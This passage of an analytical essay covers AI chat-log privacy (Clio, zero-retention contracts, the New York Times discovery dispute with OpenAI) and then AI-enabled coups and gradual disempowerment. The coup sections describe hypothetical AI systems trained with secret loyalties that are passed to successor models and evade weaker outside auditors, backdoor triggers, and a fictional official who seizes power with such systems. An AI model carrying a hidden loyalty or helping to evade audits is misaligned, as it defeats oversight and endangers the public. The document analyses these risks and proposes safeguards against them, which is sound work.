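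Some analysis of chat logs is designed to hide who wrote them. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that uses Claude to summarise conversations without identifying details and group the summaries by topic. It hides groups that are too small. Anthropic's staff can then see what people use Claude for without reading their chats. This helps with spotting misuse but, as with the warehouse survey, a provider could also learn what a group of people is planning. It could find that people in one region had begun asking how to organise a rent strike, and outsiders would know only what the provider chose to publish.

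Many businesses negotiate a *zero-retention* contract, under which the provider deletes each request as soon as it has answered it. The main arrangements differ in what data remains afterwards.

| Arrangement | Can the provider read the chat while answering? | What the provider normally keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversation | Yes | The conversation, until the user deletes it |
| Deleted or temporary ChatGPT conversation | Yes | A copy for up to 30 days |
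| Zero-retention contract | Yes | Nothing after it has answered, with narrow exceptions |
| Confidential cloud service | No, if the protections work | Nothing it can read |
| Model on the user's device | No | Nothing |

Under zero retention, the provider stores no copy of the chat that a hacker, an employee or a court could later obtain. The provider can still process the chat and run automated checks on it, and the business may keep its own record of what its staff or customers typed. Google made a comparable change when it moved location records onto users' phones, but it did so for everyone, whereas people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts cannot negotiate a contract for zero retention.

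### The New York Times and 20 million chats

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for copying millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Other publishers brought similar cases. OpenAI says the copying was fair use, which copyright law permits. One question in these cases is how often ChatGPT gives people the text of an article, and most of the evidence is in users' conversations.

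In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that people had asked it to delete. After further argument, she concluded that OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May 2025 she therefore ordered the company to preserve all the output data it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025).

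OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the publishers' demand inappropriate and promised to fight anything that compromised users' privacy. Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some probably do, but people also delete conversations about illness, debt and divorce, and the order covered those too. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025 by agreement between the parties, but it had to keep the chats it had already saved.

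The second dispute was over handing chats to the publishers. They wanted 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld her order in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein rejected the argument that this would invade users' privacy. He contrasted ChatGPT's users, who had given OpenAI their words voluntarily, with people whose phones the government had secretly tapped. His reasoning resembles the third-party doctrine and has the same weakness, because people who confide in a chatbot do not expect a newspaper's experts to read the conversation.

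Businesses had more privacy protection than individuals. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample excluded ChatGPT's business and education customers, as well as companies that build on OpenAI's models.

OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang said the redactions had made the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a more legible version in January. In March she ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs from before it began to filter out copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her finding that OpenAI had not properly prepared its witness on these matters and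 her instruction to de-identify the new logs.

De-identification helps, but Lermen and colleagues showed how much an AI agent can infer about people from what they write, even with their names removed. Although nobody consulted the users, they are probably safe in practice because the publishers' lawyers and experts have to keep the chats confidential and have little reason to look for anyone in them.

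In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that it deleted billions of conversations after they sued and compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them. They say OpenAI had to replace 5% of the chosen sample because it kept deleting chats after Wang's order. They also claim that the company had already searched its data for their articles while telling the court that it couldn't. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (PayAuthors, 2026) describes the fair-use arguments as of late October, and *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge had still not ruled on them at the start of November.

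### When deletion destroys evidence

On the privacy-centred account, OpenAI was defending the right principle, whatever its motives, because users who delete a chat can reasonably expect it to disappear. A power-centred writer would notice that OpenAI was also the defendant, and that it alone knew what its records contained and how easily it could search them. OpenAI could benefit from having less evidence against it even if it was right about users' privacy.

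The amount of evidence matters because the events a court is looking for may be rare. If one chat in 100,000 reproduces an article, a sample of 20 million should contain about 200 examples, while a sample of 20,000 will probably contain none. Deletion can also make the remaining chats unrepresentative. Suppose users delete 100,000 of a million chats. If 300 of the deleted chats and 100 of the remaining ones contain copied articles, the true rate is 4 in 10,000, but the rate among the remaining chats is only about 1 in 10,000.

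Such records are useful for more than copyright cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, citing months of conversations with ChatGPT that they had found on his phone. If he had used temporary chats, they might never have known what it told him. Researchers studying how often chatbots encourage delusions also need real conversations, as do auditors checking whether a company has described its safeguards honestly. Zero-retention and confidential services would leave all of them dependent on users who happened to save a copy.

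A regulator could require large providers to set aside a small random sample of chats before any deletions take effect, remove names and give the sample to an independent custodian. The custodian would let approved researchers search the sample but not copy it, and would destroy it after two years unless a court had asked for it. This would protect far more people than Wang's preservation order did, and the company would no longer control the only evidence about its product. But the sample would be of little use if people could withdraw their chats, since the ones they most wanted to withdraw might be the ones that mattered. It would therefore have to include some chats that people had asked the company to delete.

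## AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment

The decisions of courts, regulators and auditors restrain powerful people only as long as others carry them out. A president who defies a court still needs soldiers, police and tax officials, and some of them may refuse to help. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could remove this check. In an *AI-enabled coup*, a few people use AI to seize a state. In *gradual disempowerment*, people slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without anyone planning it. Neither has happened, so the arguments rest on history, scenarios and guesses about what AI will be able to do.

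### Rulers who no longer need people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, begins with the point that even dictators depend on others. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership sent tanks into Moscow, but officers of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Coups succeeded more than 200 times worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers staying loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to do the same.

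An organisation could lose this protection by replacing its staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to its leader, meaning only that developers have trained them to put the leader's orders first. Suppose an army buys combat robots during a tense period. The president wants the robots to obey presidential orders, so the developers train them to follow both the law and the president without specifying which comes first. The robots may then carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused.

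An AI system could also be secretly loyal. It would appear to serve the ministry or army that uses it while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, that executive could have each generation pass the loyalty to the next without any employee noticing. In June, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged in *AI Integrity* that models still lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for someone in this way, but might soon acquire them. Simpler tampering, which makes a model misbehave when it is given a particular phrase, is already possible.

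A few people might also keep the strongest systems to themselves. Forethought calculates that one project could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of an AI by 2030 if AI comes to use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would match 5 billion to 50 billion workers. Companies would have good reasons to withhold systems that excel at hacking or weapons design from customers and most employees, but they would find it harder to refuse a chief executive or a head of state.

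### Project Prometheus

One of Forethought's scenarios combines all three dangers. It follows a fictional official, Nathan Reeves, from his appointment until he seizes control of the United States.

| What happens | Information about individuals that Reeves needs |
|---|---|
| In 2030 the government puts all leading AI development and computing power under one authority, Project Prometheus, and appoints Reeves to run it | None |
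| Reeves replaces the project's researchers with AI systems that answer only to him | None beyond ordinary staff records |
| He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making future systems secretly loyal to him | None |
| Each generation of AI builds the loyalty into the next, and outside testers, whose own tools are much weaker, fail to find it | None |
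| The military adopts drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly obey Reeves | None |
| The president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, and Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state | Where the president is |

Perfect data protection would barely have slowed Reeves down, because the White House's address is public. A regulator could have enforced every rule on consent, deletion and security without finding a breach. The plan succeeds because Reeves has no colleagues who might report him, no rival project that could test his systems properly, and no soldiers who might refuse to surround the president.

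A privacy-centred writer could answer that strict rules on training data might have prevented anyone from building Prometheus, but a government that wanted the project could exempt it from those rules.

### Losing influence without a plot

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar loss of control without anyone like Reeves. They think economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and willing to cooperate, whatever their leaders want. AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

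In the economy, companies that let AI make decisions quickly would undercut companies that wait for human approval. Wages make up about 60% of American national output, and consumer spending about 70%. As AI replaces workers, they earn and spend less, so businesses have less reason to make what those workers want. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while before they collapse, so early prosperity would be little reassurance. People might still live comfortably on benefits or investments while losing their say in what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

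Hardly any of this requires information about identifiable people. Data protection law could stop an employer from recording its staff to train their replacements, but the employer only needs records of somebody doing the job. A few willing workers could sell enough data to replace all the rest, just as the answers of the 900 job seekers revealed so much about the other 100.

Governments also depend on people for taxes and for service in offices and armies, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would be in the same position. If it also replaced its officials and police with AI, fewer people could refuse an order or quietly delay it. Rozenshtein (2025) makes this argument about the American presidency in *The Unitary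 Artificial Executive*, noting that earlier expansions of the presidency were still constrained by human limitations. Elections could continue, but ministers might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing ones mean. A government can change its tax base and workforce in these ways without obtaining anyone's private information.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs and customs have always needed human followers, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. Personal data matters more here, because an AI companion that knows a user's fears can persuade her more easily. But a company could also spread harmful ideas without personal data, by testing versions of a conspiracy theory on millions of anonymous readers and promoting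 the one that spreads fastest.

An obvious response to mass unemployment is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would come to rely on the government for their living at the same time as it stopped needing their taxes. This is a reason to give people another source of power over the state, such as shares in AI companies that ministers cannot take away. However, a state strong enough to ignore its voters might also ignore their property rights.

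### What surveillance adds

Information about individuals matters most while people can still resist. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state with sole access to the best AI wins elections with carefully judged messages, monitors the population and prosecutes opponents selectively. The ruler then secretly orders a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign country, uses it to justify emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

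A government could use AI to turn ordinary records against its critics through selective prosecution. Suppose a tax office has enough staff to examine 1% of returns closely. With cheap AI labour it could examine all of them, find mistakes in a tenth, and prosecute only the critics in that tenth, all on accurate charges. A strict wall between tax records and information about people's politics would make this much harder. Data protection would therefore hinder a ruler who seizes power step by step, though it would not prevent the cyberattack.

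Surveillance can also deter organisers from acting. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down early. The state may be able to make such predictions from totals alone, like the mayor's anonymous crowd counts, but it would need names to arrest the organisers.

Reeves would have more use for personal data after his coup than before it. He could replace strikers with AI workers, but he would still face saboteurs, hostile officials and exiles trying to organise from abroad. Forethought warns that a ruler in this position could eventually replace even close allies with AI. Until then, knowing which allies were wavering would help him keep power.

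Privacy can also act as a check on coups. Officers who doubt an order need to find out whether others doubt it before anyone reports them, and encrypted messages let them do that. Power-centred writers therefore have a reason to protect private communication even if they care little about privacy for its own sake. But private communication no longer provides this check once robots have replaced the officers.

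### Proposed safeguards

Forethought wants rules against using AI for coups, technical measures to enforce them, and enough well-informed people outside any one group to intervene. The rules would include a requirement to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Companies could put such rules in their *model specs*, the documents that set out how their models should behave.

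Rules to stop AI systems from helping with coups are hard to write. If a president and a supreme court each call the other's orders illegal, an AI system that "follows the law" needs a way to decide whose orders to follow. Developers could train it to defer to a committee, but the committee could then stage the coup itself. Forethought most firmly recommends testing models on a very wide range of unusual cases. It suggests more tentatively that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

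Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties by examining the model and the data and code used to train it. Separate teams would control different stages of development, so that no executive could alter a model alone. In the Prometheus scenario, however, the outside testers fail because their own AI is much weaker. Audits therefore depend on another of Forethought's proposals, to give employees, auditors and legislators from all major parties access to strong systems and tell them what the strongest systems can do.

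Armies could also buy robots from several suppliers. If four companies each provided a quarter of an army's robots, a disloyal supplier would control only that quarter. But a quarter might be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. All four suppliers' robots might also have the same hidden loyalty if the suppliers used the same company's AI to design them.

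Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, borrows further safeguards from nuclear weapons. Some ensure that forces act only on genuine orders, or limit how much of the force one compromised part can reach. Others check the order itself, for example by requiring a second person's approval or allowing subordinates to refuse illegal commands. Torges expects commanders to welcome protection against hackers but resist constraints on their own decisions. This resistance is a serious problem because even a system that authenticates orders perfectly will carry out a genuine order from a president who is planning a coup.

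#### Safeguards that need more data

Some of these measures conflict with privacy. A plotter's requests to an AI system may each look harmless, so Forethought wants companies to log how people use powerful models and review the patterns later. It also proposes that AI systems alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. Yet Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, which makes it hard for companies to notice abuse. Deleting every request immediately protects the privacy of a benefit claimant whose file an official has uploaded, but it also shields the official from scrutiny.

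A sensible compromise would be to log people's AI use more closely the more power they hold. Recording what ministers, generals and AI executives ask their most capable systems would reduce the privacy of relatively few people and could reveal a great deal of misconduct. There is much less reason to keep every citizen's conversations. An independent body could hold the records, since a minister who controlled them could edit them.

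Gradual disempowerment is harder to guard against than a coup because no one orders it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, requiring human approval for critical choices, taxing AI revenue, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. They also want closer monitoring of how AI systems influence their users, which could mean examining private conversations. They admit that companies will try to evade costly limits and that a country acting alone may fall behind its rivals. They think no one yet has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

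### What companies and governments had adopted by late 2026

AI companies have relied more on their own promises than on outside checks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) prohibits using the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. Its highest-level rules bind OpenAI's business customers as well as ordinary users. But OpenAI writes those rules and can change them, so they offer less protection against OpenAI's own leaders than against anyone else. OpenAI also acknowledges in the document that its models do not yet follow it fully.

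OpenAI's chief executive went further in April in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He promised to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few" and said that AI companies should not make the key decisions about AI alone. He also promised to explain any change to these principles, which would help outsiders notice a change but would not let them prevent it.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks by July. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that these frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Those gaps matter especially for coups, because executives are easiest to restrain when someone else has the authority to say no to them.

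Governments have done little to restrain their own use of AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that every US government body able to evaluate the leading models belongs to the executive branch. These bodies have good reason to check models for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but none to check for loyalty to the executive itself, and no independent auditor does so. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the robots in most coup scenarios.

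The Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, so it had several suppliers. It has since cut off one of them, Anthropic, for insisting on limits in its contract. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought had hoped that a government would find it hard to change such contracts on its own, but the dispute makes that look less likely. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress asks legislators to put safety, ethical and legal requirements into the 2027 defence bill.

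### Does any of this end in catastrophe?

People already hand many decisions to software and take them back when it fails. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation does not by itself lead to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how each of these would fail. Kulveit and colleagues offer explanations, such as competition that puts anyone who keeps humans in charge at a disadvantage, but their account of how people might lose control is more convincing than their case that nobody could recover it.

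*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption, that AI will keep improving without interruption while societies weaken. If AI damaged the economies that pay for chips and power stations, it might halt its own progress. This objection is strongest against accounts in which AI wears down economies and governments until they collapse. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues' milder version, in which the economy booms but depends less on people.

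On Pettit's theory, a president with an army of obedient robots dominates the population even if he never uses them. A power-centred writer can therefore object to the army without predicting catastrophe. The likelihood of catastrophe still matters for deciding how much to spend on prevention and how much useful automation to give up.

#### Rivals

Several companies still compete to build the best AI, and each has reasons to expose a rival's plot. Forethought accepts that a coup is much more likely with a single leading project. But it expects the number of leading projects to fall, because training costs keep rising, a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead, and governments may merge projects for security. Even if several projects remain in the lead, an executive could corrupt one company's systems, and a president could take control of several companies' systems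 at once.

Rivalry protects less against gradual disempowerment, because it is one of the causes. A company that keeps human managers for the sake of democracy may lose customers to one that replaces them with AI, and a country that keeps human soldiers may fear losing a war. Kulveit and colleagues add that businesses, governments and cultural movements don't reliably correct one another on the public's behalf. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their money to influence politicians and popular attitudes.

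The two models therefore imply different policies. A single, cautious government project could slow the race that pushes people aside, but Reeves's coup begins with such a project. Forethought would avoid a single project unless other dangers made it necessary, and would then require oversight by courts, legislators and possibly allied countries. This order of preference seems right, because governments can slow a race by agreeing on common rules, but removing someone in Reeves's position may be very difficult.

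#### Sharing dangerous systems

If everyone had the strongest AI, no small group could easily overpower the rest, but terrorists and criminals would have it too. Forethought replies that access should depend on the ability. The public could have systems skilled at political strategy. People who defend important networks should get hacking systems first, and several government bodies should jointly oversee weapons research without sharing it widely. Having a dozen independent groups hold the strongest AI instead of one would remove much of the danger of a coup, while giving far fewer potential criminals access than a public release would.

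Anthropic tried something like this in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected organisations access to secure their software. This gave defenders a head start, but it also left one company to decide which organisations deserved protection, much as Apple and Google had decided what contact-tracing apps could do. A public body could choose the recipients instead, as long as it did not answer only to the president whose power the recipients were supposed to check.

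#### How likely is it?

No one can measure the risk of an AI-enabled coup, which Forethought calls "alarmingly high". Suppose a coup requires five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened. The coup then has about a 3% chance of succeeding. With ten independent routes like this, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%. If each step has a 20% chance instead, that falls to about 0.3%. Real routes would share steps, so they would not be independent, and no data can show whether 50% or 20% is closer to the truth.

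In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Tom Davidson rejected the claim that AI-enabled coups are science fiction. He pointed out that military coups are common when people can get away with them, and that democracy has been the exception in history. This is good evidence that some people would want to seize power. It is weaker evidence on the disputed question of whether AI will give them the means. The stable democracies Forethought worries about have also had very few coups.

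Another objection is that a leader strong enough to stage a coup could first remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that many people would take power only if they had an easy chance, so even removable safeguards could prevent most attempts. Removing them would also alert others. And since leaders do not know who will be in a position to seize power, most have an interest in restraining everyone. They would probably accept that last argument more readily now than after one of them has gained a lead.

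### Future coups and present harms

Time spent on Nathan Reeves leaves less for women whose photographs Grok altered or claimants whom a welfare model has wrongly refused. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that people disagree about how to divide attention between such harms and extreme risks. People who prioritise extreme risks argue that nobody can learn from a permanent mistake. Critics can answer that this reasoning would justify almost any expense on almost any frightening story, and that AI companies may prefer to discuss imaginary disasters rather than real ones that lead to lawsuits.

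Some evidence suggests that one concern does not displace the other. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential threats from AI did not make people less worried about its immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. But the experiments did not test the harder choice faced by a regulator with a fixed budget and 20 engineers.

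Focusing on present harms can also leave a country less prepared for later ones. A legislature that thinks of AI mainly as a threat to personal data may approve an automated police force because it keeps citizens' files secure, without asking whether anyone could refuse the orders it is given.

Some measures address both present harms and the risk of a coup. Independent audits of government AI could help welfare claimants today and make it harder for a minister to install systems with hidden loyalties later. Whistleblower protections would help employees who report a carelessly designed deepfake tool as well as those who discover a hidden loyalty. Research on detecting such loyalties does not help current victims, so it needs separate funding, and it has to begin before an army depends on systems that nobody knows how to check.
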